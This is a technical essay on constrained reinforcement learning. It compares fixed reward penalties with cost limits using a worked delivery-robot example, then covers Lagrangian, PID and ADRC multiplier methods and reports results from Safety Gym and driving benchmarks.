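The delivery robot makes it possible to check the complaint about weights exactly. Its short route pays 10 at an expected cost of 0.5, its long route pays 4 at no cost, and the limit is 0.2. With a penalty weight $w$, a robot that takes the short route with probability $p$ scores

$$p\,(10 - 0.5w) + (1-p)\,4 = 4 + p\,(6 - 0.5w).$$

This is linear in $p$, so the best choice is at one end of the range unless the slope is zero, which happens at $w = 12$.

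| Setting | Best behaviour | Expected cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight below 12 | Always the short route | 0.5 | 10 |
| Weight of exactly 12 | Any mixture | 0 to 0.5 | 4 to 10 |
| Weight above 12 | Always the long route | 0 | 4 |
| Limit of 0.2 | Short route 40% of the time | 0.2 | 6.4 |

No fixed penalty weight makes the 40% policy the only optimal one. At a weight of 12, it is optimal, but so is every other policy, including the one that breaks the limit on every trip, so even a designer who knew this weight could not rely on it to produce the 40% policy.

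*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the general reason to prefer constraints. Adding weighted costs to the reward produces an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the CMDP, then even with the best possible weight, some optimal policies of the ordinary MDP do not solve the CMDP. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy earns the same on average, so a player who knows the opponent's strategy has no reason to mix evenly, but only an even mixture is safe once the opponent can respond.

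With a limit of 0.1, the robot should take the short route 20% of the time, and with a limit of 0.4, it should do so 80% of the time. The critical weight is 12 in both cases, so the limit cannot be inferred from the weight. If the rewards double to 20 and 8, the critical weight rises to 24, but the meaning of a limit of 0.2 does not change.

However, an example with only two routes is a special case that favours constraints. Suppose we add a third route with an expected cost of 0.2. If its reward is 8, any weight between about 6.7 and 20 makes the robot take it every time, which is also the best policy under the limit. A fixed weight therefore works well and doesn't need to be chosen precisely. If the third route's reward is only 6, no weight makes the robot choose it. At a weight of 12 it scores 3.6 against 4 for the other two, and at any other weight one of them beats it by more. A robot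 that may randomise loses nothing, because a mixture of the original routes gives an expected reward of 6.4 within the limit. But a designer who insists on deterministic behaviour would want the third route and could not get it with a fixed weight.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, first argue against fixed penalties in deep learning on the grounds that sometimes no penalty weight gives the constrained solution. In their example, the task is to minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. With a penalty on $\sin x$, a weight below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which ignores the constraint, and a weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which satisfies the constraint by more than necessary and makes $\cos x$ as large as possible. Minimising a weighted sum can reach only points where the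 trade-off curve between the two quantities is convex. In a CMDP where every randomised policy is available, the curve has the required shape everywhere, which underlies the strong duality that Lagrangian methods use. A neural network may not be able to represent all those policies, and nobody knows the shape of its curve before training.

### Penalties on the violation

Everything so far concerns penalties on the cost itself. A designer could instead penalise only the part of the expected cost that exceeds the limit, and score a whole policy by

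$$J_r(\pi) - \beta \max\big(J_c(\pi) - d,\ 0\big).$$

In the two-route problem, any $\beta$ above 12 makes the 40% policy the unique optimum. Additional short trips incur no penalty up to the limit, and beyond it the penalty for each one exceeds the reward it adds. Squaring the excess makes the penalty smoother, but the robot then exceeds the limit by $6/\beta$ for $\beta$ of 20 or more, so its expected cost is 0.3 at $\beta = 60$ and 0.21 at $\beta = 600$. This matches the general rule in *CSPO* (2026) that smooth penalties typically reproduce the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink can do so at a finite weight, under further conditions. Large weights also make gradient estimates noisier and can make agents overcautious.

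*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) bases a learning method on the squared version. It also notes that, with sampled data, the algorithm must estimate both the violation and its gradient, and that combining the two estimates introduces bias.

These penalties don't justify the simple reward $r - w\,c$, and the two-route calculation still counts against its fixed weight $w$. The penalties depend on the expected cost of the whole policy, which the agent cannot observe at any single step, so a designer cannot write them into an ordinary reward. They also contain the limit $d$. They are really methods for solving a constrained problem, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt them from their criticism for that reason.

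### Are limits easier to specify than weights?

Ray and colleagues give reasons to expect that designers will find limits easier to work with than penalties. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on this question in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They had video games in mind, and several of them did the work at Ubisoft, a game company whose developers want computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways.

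Roy and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal in a small arena while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, keep off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties. For each requirement they tested seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and they trained one agent for three million steps on each combination of weights.

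| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker, lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava, energy | 343 | 0 |

The marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, so the agent met the marker requirement at all seven weights. Lava lies in the way, so the agent walks through it if the lava penalty is small and gives up on the goal if the penalty is large.

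The constrained version used cost functions that equal 1 when an event occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time steps in which the event occurs, so the designer can write "in lava at most 1% of the time" without knowing typical cost totals. A Lagrangian method set the weights during training. When five requirements were tested one at a time, the agent met each of them in results averaged over five seeds.

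With all five requirements at once, the agent learned to satisfy them but made no progress towards the goal, much as an overpenalised agent would. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then met every requirement and did the task, and it learned faster still when the weight on the success constraint also multiplied the ordinary reward. The same method worked with four requirements in a much larger open-world map, where training took up to 50 million steps.

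The result of 0 in 343 supports constraints, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The agents with five constraints trained for ten million steps, more than three times as long as the agents with fixed penalties. A grid of seven values per weight is coarse, and an experienced engineer would search more cleverly, as the paper acknowledges. The successful method also had an extra constraint and normalised multipliers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using limits instead of weights. The success constraint also removes some of the separation between task and safety that Ray and colleagues wanted. No human designers took part, so the experiment measures how many training runs each approach needs and leaves open whether people find limits easier to think about.

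Roy and colleagues still tuned their constrained method, changing the multipliers' learning rate from 0.03 to 0.00005 and the interval between multiplier updates from 2,000 steps to one between the arena and the open world. Ramirez and colleagues argue persuasively that a badly chosen learning rate only leads to a poor solution of the right problem, whereas a badly chosen penalty changes the problem being solved.

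They illustrate the difference with a classifier that must assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as learning rates for a multiplier, 15 of them brought the average to 70%. Those runs reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They admit that a finer search might find a weight that works, but they cite a network-pruning task in which a search by repeated halving took seven full training runs to find an acceptable weight, while a constrained method could reach the target in one.

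Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea at a larger scale in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They trained a vision-language model with three billion parameters to plan driving routes on the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark, which scores each scene between 0 and 1. The score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or drives in the wrong direction. They compared fixed weights with a 1% limit on each of these violations.

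| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Best fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| The score itself as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Limits of 1% | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Training with fixed weights made the model worse. Using the benchmark score as the reward also failed, because a single violation removes the whole reward signal and the agent then learns little from a nearly good plan. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights, both chosen by hand, one equal and one picked after looking at the model's existing weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't show how weights found by a proper search would perform.

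The constrained model did not meet its limits on the test scenes either. It avoided causing a collision in 95.7% of the real scenes and stayed on the drivable area in 92.8%, against a target of 99%. Ramirez and colleagues list among the counterarguments to their own position that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. They reply that penalties generalise no better, which is fair, but stating an outcome as a constraint still does not guarantee that the model will achieve it on new data.

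### Has the specification problem only moved?

Ray and colleagues raise an objection from research on alignment, the problem of making an agent act as its users intend. Much unsafe behaviour comes from mistakes in the reward function. A CMDP still needs a reward function, and it also needs cost functions and limits, so a critic can say that it moves the problem without solving it.

Proponents of constraints argue that they are compatible with methods that learn goals from people, since a technique that learns a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes to learn constraints from example texts. A learned cost may still be incorrect.

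Suppose the robot's collision sensor misses half of all collisions. The short route's measured cost is then 0.25 instead of 0.5. The robot can take the short route 80% of the time and appear to meet the limit, but its true expected cost is 0.4, twice the limit. A penalty also fails. With a weight of 20, the robot always takes the long route with a working sensor and always takes the short route if the sensor is faulty. The critic is therefore right that constraints don't protect against a bad cost function, since they replace only the penalty's weight.

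Replacing the penalty weight with a limit helps less if the limit is just as hard to choose, a drawback that García and Fernández raised. Roy and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to find out what costs were normal. Costs that count events avoid this problem because a limit such as "1% of the time" is easy to understand. But they don't measure severity, so brushing against an object counts the same as smashing it.

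Ramirez and colleagues give a more practical reply based on accountability. A limit is a claim about the finished system that outsiders can check. Relaxing it visibly changes the problem, whereas lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. On this view, a constraint moves the specification problem to where other people can inspect it. They add that the argument doesn't apply when a quantity is only a preference with no natural threshold, which a penalty describes better.

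### Constraints as part of the objective

A discussion of *Exploring safe exploration*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, raises a different doubt, about whether constraints have much to do with exploration. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, said that machine learning researchers currently use "safe exploration" to mean that the agent should avoid accidental mistakes, as judged by an engineer outside the system. Training a self-driving car without any collisions would be an example. Hubinger found "accident" too unclear and preferred to speak of improving exploration across episodes, in which the agent tries things that may hurt its current performance so that later policies improve.

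Hubinger regards constraints as part of the base objective, the goal that training optimises, "only specified slightly differently". On this view, writing a constraint is mainly a way of stating the right goal, and it contributes to safe exploration only so far as it restricts what the agent tries while learning. Shah replied that the algorithms in Safety Gym improve exploration when judged from the engineer's perspective, which he thought made good sense for present-day systems.

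Hubinger's classification fits the definition of a CMDP, but "slightly" understates the difference between a constraint and a reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that no single reward function of states and actions ranks all policies as a constrained objective does, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets. In the two-route example, policies under the limit improve as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.4, and those past 0.4 rank below every feasible policy. The expected return from any ordinary reward is a straight line in $p$, so it cannot rise and then fall.

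Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly because training rarely finds the exact optimum. They show that for any deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal, but this is little help to a designer who does not yet know which policy to choose.

Aray, a commenter who had worked on Safety Gym, questioned the sharp line between wanted and unwanted behaviour. For example, the owner of a robot arm would like it to stop moving in ways that wear out its joints, even though this wear is not an accident like crashing into a table. Aray expected, without much confidence, that future systems would face a continuous range of such cases. A penalty per unit of wear may be more natural than a limit.

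### Multi-objective learning

Ray and colleagues accept that their argument for separating safety from the task also supports multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives the agent several reward signals. They prefer constraints because of saturation, meaning that once a cost is below its threshold, reducing it further brings no benefit. They say that this threshold has no standard equivalent in the multi-objective formulation.

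That depends on how broadly one defines the formulation. Skalse and Abate define a multi-objective goal as any rule that ranks policies by several expected returns, which includes the constrained objective. It also includes the lexicographic rule, which puts one objective first and uses the next only to break ties. If the delivery robot minimised cost first and maximised pay second, it would always take the long route and earn 4, whereas a cost limit of 0.2 allows it to earn 6.4. So the threshold matters, but under this definition it distinguishes one multi-objective rule from another.

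Some multi-objective methods produce a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs and let the designer choose among them. For the two routes, these policies form a line along which each additional 0.1 of expected cost raises the return by 1.2. With a constrained method, the designer must choose the limit before seeing that line, or train again with several limits.

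## Lagrangian methods, which learn the penalty weight during training

A Lagrangian method trains the agent on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$ and learns the weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, during training. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the agent's cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. The designer chooses only the limit, and almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent on the penalised reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the approach as perhaps the most commonly used one in constrained reinforcement learning.

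### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

For one cost function, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Suppose the designer picks a policy and an opponent then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push $L$ down without end by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is feasible, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_r(\pi)$. The designer's best choice is therefore the best feasible policy:

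$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda) = \max_{\pi\ \text{feasible}} J_r(\pi) = P^*.$$

This is only the original problem in another form. The practical gain comes from reversing the order, so that $\lambda$ comes first:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda), \qquad D^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda).$$

With $\lambda$ fixed, $\lambda d$ is a constant, so maximising $L$ over policies means solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. The outer (dual) problem has one variable for each constraint and is convex no matter how complicated the policies are. Its objective $D(\lambda)$ is never below $P^*$, because the best feasible policy gives $L$ a value of at least $P^*$.

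For the delivery robot, which takes the short route with probability $p$,

$$L = 4 + 6p - \lambda\,(0.5p - 0.2).$$

As with a fixed penalty, the robot switches from the short route to the long one at a weight of 12, so $D(\lambda)$ is $10 - 0.3\lambda$ below 12 and $4 + 0.2\lambda$ above it. $D(\lambda)$ is lowest at $\lambda = 12$, where both formulas give 6.4, the return of the best feasible policy.

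To find that point, an algorithm can go downhill on $D$. The slope of $D$ at $\lambda$ is $-(J_c(\pi_\lambda) - d)$, where $\pi_\lambda$ is the maximising policy, so the update is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

with learning rate $\eta$. The only new quantity it needs is an estimate of the current policy's cost.

### Strong duality

In general $D^*$ can be larger than $P^*$, and then the penalized problem differs from the constrained one even with the best weight. Strong duality means that $D^*$ and $P^*$ are equal. Textbook theorems guarantee it for problems that are concave in the variable being chosen, but return is not a concave function of the action probabilities. Strong duality still holds in small CMDPs because they can be written as linear programs over occupancy measures, and linear programs have no such gap. In *Constrained Reinforcement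 Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved strong duality for continuous states and actions when rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (the Slater condition).

Their proof treats the best achievable return as a function of the cost limit. Occupancy measures form a convex set, so for any two limits, some policy has an occupancy measure exactly halfway between those of the two optimal policies. Its return and cost are also halfway between theirs, so the best return at the middle limit is at least the average of the best returns at the other two. The function is therefore concave, which together with the Slater condition rules out a duality gap.

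The robot's curve is $4 + 12d$ up to a limit of 0.5 and flat at 10 from there on. Its slope, 12, is the optimal multiplier, which is thus a price: the return gained for each extra unit of permitted cost. The Slater condition holds because the long route costs 0.2 less than the limit allows. This slack also caps the price. If a policy $\bar\pi$ has slack, then

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{P^* - J_r(\bar\pi)}{d - J_c(\bar\pi)},$$

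here $(6.4 - 4)/0.2 = 12$. When every policy has almost no slack, the cap is very high, and the multiplier may have a long way to climb.

Small changes to the problem can break strong duality. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the designer knows a transition probability only to within an interval and plans for the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this example, but it vanishes when the interval shrinks to a single value.

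### What the theorem leaves when the policy is a network

The proof needs every policy to be available, including the halfway ones. A network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if the network can imitate any policy closely, with a total error in its action probabilities of at most $\epsilon$ in every state. The dual value $D_\theta^*$ over network policies then satisfies

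$$P^* \ge D_\theta^* \ge P^* - \big(B_{r} + \lambda_\epsilon^* B_{c}\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_r$ and $B_c$ bound the reward and cost per step and $\lambda_\epsilon^*$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With both bounds at 1, a multiplier of 12, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 13, on a scale where no policy can earn more than 100. An error of one percentage point in each state is thus already expensive in the worst case.

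The paper acknowledges that most networks used in practice do not meet the condition. For continuous actions, they typically output the mean of a normal distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot represent a policy that sometimes swerves left and sometimes right but never goes straight.

Paternain and colleagues also prove that the multiplier update reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum, provided that the learning algorithm comes within some $\delta$ of the best policy for every $\lambda$. Nobody can check this condition for a deep network. The result also bounds only the dual value $D(\lambda)$, and a policy can attain a nearly optimal dual value while earning too little or breaking the limit. At $\lambda = 12.1$ the robot's dual value is 6.42, almost exactly the optimum, but the policy that attains it always takes the long route and earns 4. At $\lambda = 11.9$ the dual value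 is 6.43, and the policy breaks the limit on every trip.

Their own experiment uses a grid with a safe bridge and a shorter, unsafe one, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When they solved each penalised problem exactly, the gap almost vanished. With one policy-gradient step per multiplier update, it shrank more slowly, though the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. Merging neighbouring squares, so that the policy could not tell them apart, widened the gap. With the coarsest merging, the agent learned no successful policy.

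### PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues included in their Safety Gym study, applies the multiplier update to proximal policy optimization (PPO). The only additions PPO needs are the multiplier and its update, according to *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation for OmniSafe, a library of safe learning algorithms.

1. The agent acts with its current policy and records rewards and costs. In Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a round has 20,000 steps.
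2. The algorithm averages the total cost of the recorded episodes and updates $\lambda$ with the rule above.
3. Two separate value networks, one for reward and one for cost, supply estimates of the reward advantage $A_r$ and the cost advantage $A_c$ of every recorded action.
4. The algorithm combines them into a single advantage, $A = (A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$.
5. PPO's clipped objective, with $A$ in place of the usual advantage, updates the policy over several passes through the data.
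6. Both value networks train on the new data, and the next round begins.

The division by $1+\lambda$ keeps a large multiplier from causing a very large policy change. Stooke and colleagues keep the two value networks separate because $\lambda$ can change quickly, which would leave a single network trained on $r - \lambda c$ out of date.

The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for SafePO, a similar library, gives a default cost limit of 25, an initial multiplier $\lambda$ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. If the average episode cost is 50, the plain update rule raises $\lambda$ to $0.001 + 0.035 \times (50 - 25) = 0.876$. An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3 then has a combined advantage of $(2 - 2.628)/1.876$, or about −0.33, so PPO makes it less likely. One round earlier, when $\lambda$ was near zero, PPO would have made it more likely.

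The implementation differs from the theory in some details. The cost limit is usually undiscounted while training is discounted, so the policy and the multiplier are not updated on quite the same Lagrangian. Convergence proofs also assume that the policy settles before $\lambda$ changes, whereas PPO-Lagrangian updates both in every round. The designer no longer sets the penalty weight, but has to set the multiplier's initial value and learning rate instead. According to OmniSafe, a large value for either can leave the agent with a low reward, and small values can lead to violations.

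### Why the policy keeps switching

Even with perfect estimates and an exact solution in every round, the delivery robot never settles. Below $\lambda = 12$ it takes the short route, its cost exceeds the limit by 0.3, and $\lambda$ rises by $0.3\eta$. Above 12 it takes the long route, its cost is 0.2 below the limit, and $\lambda$ falls by $0.2\eta$. With $\eta = 1$ and a start at 11.95, the rounds go like this:

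| Round | $\lambda$ | Route | Expected cost | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.95 | Short | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 12.25 | Long | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 12.05 | Long | 0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 11.85 | Short | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 12.15 | Long | 0 | −0.2 |

After round 5, $\lambda$ is back at 11.95 and the cycle repeats. The robot takes the short route in two rounds out of five, so its average cost is 0.2 and its average return is 6.4, exactly the optimum. But the policy isn't optimal in any single round. In the two short-route rounds the cost is 0.3 over the limit, and in the other three the robot gives up return to be safer than the constraint requires. A smaller $\eta$ makes $\lambda$ swing less, but the policy still switches between always taking the short route and never taking it.

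A smaller $\eta$ also makes the start worse. From $\lambda = 0$, the robot needs $40/\eta$ rounds to reach 12, and it breaks the limit in every one of them. This follows from a general property of the update. Each round raises $\lambda$ by at least $\eta$ times the excess cost, so over $K$ rounds

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \le \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

If $\lambda$ stays bounded, the average excess over the constraint limit goes to zero. This does not guarantee that any single policy is safe, because safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. Regret bounds for Lagrangian learners therefore have to specify whether they allow this offsetting.

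Theorists call this average-iterate convergence, where an iterate is the policy at one round. To apply such a result exactly, a designer would have to store every policy from training and pick one at random at the start of each episode. The expected return and cost of this mixture are the averages over the stored policies. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't have the same effect, because behaviour is not linear in the parameters. In practice people deploy the last network or a good late one, so they need last-iterate convergence, in which the policies themselves approach the optimum.

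*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes a third approach, building the switching into the deployed policy. It accepts strong duality but points out that the best weight may not identify the best policy, as at $\lambda = 12$, where every mixture of routes scores the same. Its agent observes $\lambda$ as part of the state and keeps updating it during deployment. The delivery robot would then raise and lower $\lambda$ from one stretch of work to the next and take the short route 40% of the time.

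### Methods whose last policy converges

Taking small steps instead of solving each round exactly does not cure the switching. Suppose the robot changes $p$ a little in each round, in proportion to the slope $6 - 0.5\lambda$, while $\lambda$ changes in proportion to $0.5p - 0.2$. The pair $(p, \lambda)$ then circles the solution $(0.4,\ 12)$. With a step size of 0.2 for both, its distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per round until $p$ reaches 0 or 1.

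*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding et al., 2023) analyses the two standard remedies. The first, regularisation, adds a small bonus $\tau$ for random behaviour to the policy's objective and a small quadratic term, $\tau\lambda^2/2$, to the multiplier's. These terms make the policy and multiplier settle, but slightly off the target. For the robot with $\tau = 0.001$, they settle at an expected cost of 0.212, so the designer would have to shrink $\tau$ or tighten the limit. Ding and colleagues prove that the policies approach an optimal constrained policy at a sublinear rate, meaning that progress slows as the error shrinks.

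The second remedy is an optimistic gradient. Each step replaces the current slope $g_k$ with $2g_k - g_{k-1}$, an extrapolated guess at the next slope. In the robot's problem, with the same step size of 0.2, this turns growth of 0.5% per round into shrinkage of about 0.5%. Ding and colleagues prove that this version converges at a linear rate, meaning the error falls by at least a constant factor per round.

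These results assume a discounted CMDP with finitely many states and actions, a Slater condition, and exact values for every policy. The linear rate also requires all optimal policies to have the same state visitation frequencies. An extension to function approximation keeps the sublinear rate, with extra error terms for the estimates, but its parametrisations are much simpler than a deep network.

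Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) also build on optimistic gradients in *ReLOAD*. They observed that agents in practice alternate between satisfying the constraint and earning reward, and rarely do both at once. Their guarantee relies on exact gradients and on the CMDP being convex when written in terms of occupancy measures. They also tested a version with neural networks on continuous control tasks. Neither condition holds there, so the support for that version is experimental.

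### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues analyzed the oscillation as a control engineering problem. The plain update adds up past violations, so $\lambda$ is always proportional to the accumulated excess. This is integral control, which reacts late and keeps correcting after the error has gone. In their training runs, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

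The two-route problem shows the mechanism. For very small steps, with $\alpha$ as the multiplier's learning rate, the small-step dynamics above become

$$\ddot p = -0.25\,\alpha\,(p - 0.4),$$

the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. In larger problems the curvature of the return and the cost can supply some friction, but in this one both are straight lines and there is none. If $\lambda$ also responds to the current excess with strength $\beta$, a second term appears:

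$$\ddot p = -0.25\,\alpha\,(p - 0.4) - 0.25\,\beta\,\dot p.$$

This term is friction, and $p$ comes to rest at 0.4.

The full method adds a third response, to rising costs. With $\Delta_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ for the current excess and $I_k = \max(0,\ I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ for the accumulated excess,

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max(0,\ J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1}))\big).$$

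PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero leaves only the integral term, which is the plain method. Suppose $K_P = 0.25$, $K_I = 0.001$ and $K_D = 0$, the cost is 10 over the limit, and the accumulated excess is 1,000. Then $\lambda = 2.5 + 1 = 3.5$. When the cost returns to the limit, $\lambda$ immediately drops to 1. With the plain method, $\lambda$ would have been about 1 throughout.

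Stooke and colleagues tested this with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks, with robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged one with 12 joints. They varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude, averaged four runs per setting, and summed the excess cost over training. Setting $K_P$ to 0.25 or 1 clearly lowered this total on all four tasks for every $K_I$ below 0.1. A very high $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the return. On one task with the four-legged robot, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

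They also addressed a problem that affects every Lagrangian method. The optimal multiplier grows in proportion to the rewards, so multiplying all rewards by ten makes the old controller settings ten times too weak. To correct for this, they rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. On the simplest task, training then looked nearly the same with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

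Later comparisons were less favourable. Sootla and colleagues used PID-Lagrangian as a baseline for Sauté RL and found no significant difference between it and the plain Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, both versions had a return of 2.91. The PID version had a lower mean cost (13.72 against 16.65) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). Like Point Goal, this task is a weak test, since TRPO without a constraint had a mean cost of only 19.88.

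### How sensitive training is to the weight

In an extended version of their study, Spoor and colleagues measured how the multiplier affects return and cost. They trained PPO with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with ten seeds for each weight and 35 million steps per run. The profiles of return and cost against the weight differ in shape and scale across tasks. The weight at which the cost crosses 25 also varies, with no rule that would let a designer guess it. On the four navigation tasks of the original paper, the best weight rose with task difficulty but fell for the hardest task.

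These profiles also identify the best fixed weight in hindsight, which is a fair baseline for the automatic update. On two of the four navigation tasks, the plain update ended with the same return and cost as this weight, and on the other two it did better. Doing better would be impossible if training always found the best policy for a given weight. Spoor and colleagues attribute the improvement to the very different course that training takes when the weight can change.

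Learning the weight also brought costs much closer to the cost limit of 25 in the four velocity tasks, in which a robot must run fast without exceeding a speed limit. The fixed weights taken from the profiles led to final average costs between 0.5 and 6.3, far more cautious than necessary, while both automatic rules, plain and PID, led to averages between 16.8 and 29.8. Some of the automatic rules' averages are above the cost limit, and the spread across seeds means that single runs can exceed it even where the average does not.

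Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control shifts the stability problem to the choice of its settings and does not consistently beat the plain update. Their evidence for this is weaker than the rest of the study because they tested only one configuration, with $K_P = K_I = 10^{-4}$ and $K_D = 0$. With equal gains, the proportional term contributes no more than one extra update of the integral term would, so it adds very little damping. Stooke and colleagues often set $K_P$ hundreds of times larger than $K_I$. The comparison shows that PID control can bring little benefit, but not how well a strongly damped version would have performed.

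### ADRC: a limit that tightens gradually

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to make such tuning unnecessary. They borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from the 1990s that treats everything unknown about a system as one disturbance, estimates that disturbance from recent measurements, and cancels it.

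Their model says that the acceleration of the cost equals an unknown disturbance minus $\lambda$. (The paper prints a plus sign, but its update rule follows only with a minus.) The multiplier also steers the cost towards a moving target $r(t)$ in place of the fixed limit. The target starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to $d$. With $e = J_c - r$ for the distance from the target, $k_p$ and $k_d$ for two gains, and $\omega$ for the speed at which the disturbance estimate adapts, the rule is

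$$\lambda = (k_p + \omega k_d)\,e + (k_d + \omega)\,\dot e + \omega k_p \int e\,dt - \ddot r.$$

If the target is fixed at $d$, this is a PID controller with its gains written differently. The method therefore adds a moving target and a procedure that keeps recomputing $\omega$ from the observed costs. According to the accompanying theorem, the rule estimates disturbances more accurately and with less delay than integral control when $\omega is large enough. The theorem applies to the simplified model of the cost and assumes bounds on how fast the disturbance can change.

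The experiments combined each rule with four base algorithms: PPO, TRPO, DDPG and TD3. Only the last two learn from stored data collected by earlier policies. The table gives the percentage of training during which the cost was over the limit on two tasks, one where a car pushes a box and one where a racing car drives to a goal.

| Base algorithm | CarPush: plain / PID / ADRC | RacecarGoal: plain / PID / ADRC |
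|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 / 62 / 42 | 81 / 72 / 47 |
| TRPO | 55 / 45 / 29 | 64 / 49 / 34 |
| DDPG | 66 / 52 / 47 | 71 / 72 / 68 |
| TD3 | 81 / 70 / 41 | 75 / 73 / 71 |

ADRC has the lowest figure in every case, but with DDPG and TD3 on the racing car the improvement is within the variation between runs. Even the best combination was over the limit for 29% of training. Some of these violations are by design, because the moving target allows them early in training.

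In an ablation test with PPO on the racing-car task, the full method exceeded the limit for 33% of training. Removing only the adaptive $\omega$ raised this to 54%, and removing only the moving target raised it to 65%, compared with 79% for PID. Most of the improvement over PID therefore disappears without the moving target, which tightens the limit gradually. A designer could add this feature to any Lagrangian method.

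The tuning problem also remains. On the same task, changing $k_p$ from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, and varying the moving target's speed gave rates between 33% and 63%. All of these settings beat the two baselines, which supports a claim of robustness relative to them. On a task with a swimming robot, ADRC with PPO broke the limit 14% of the time after training, compared with 28% for PID, at nearly the same return (29.4 against 30.1).

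### A separate multiplier for each state

A single limit on expected cost needs only one multiplier, but the per-state constraints discussed earlier need one for every state. In a continuous state space, these multipliers form a function $\lambda(s)$, which a second neural network has to represent. For a driving robot, this network should output a large multiplier just in front of an obstacle and one near zero in an empty hall.

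*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, gives conditions under which such a scheme converges to a locally optimal policy with probability 1. The value networks must learn fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier network most slowly. For each of the three, the step sizes must sum to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. The constant learning rates common in deep learning fail the condition on the squares and can respect the order of speeds only loosely.

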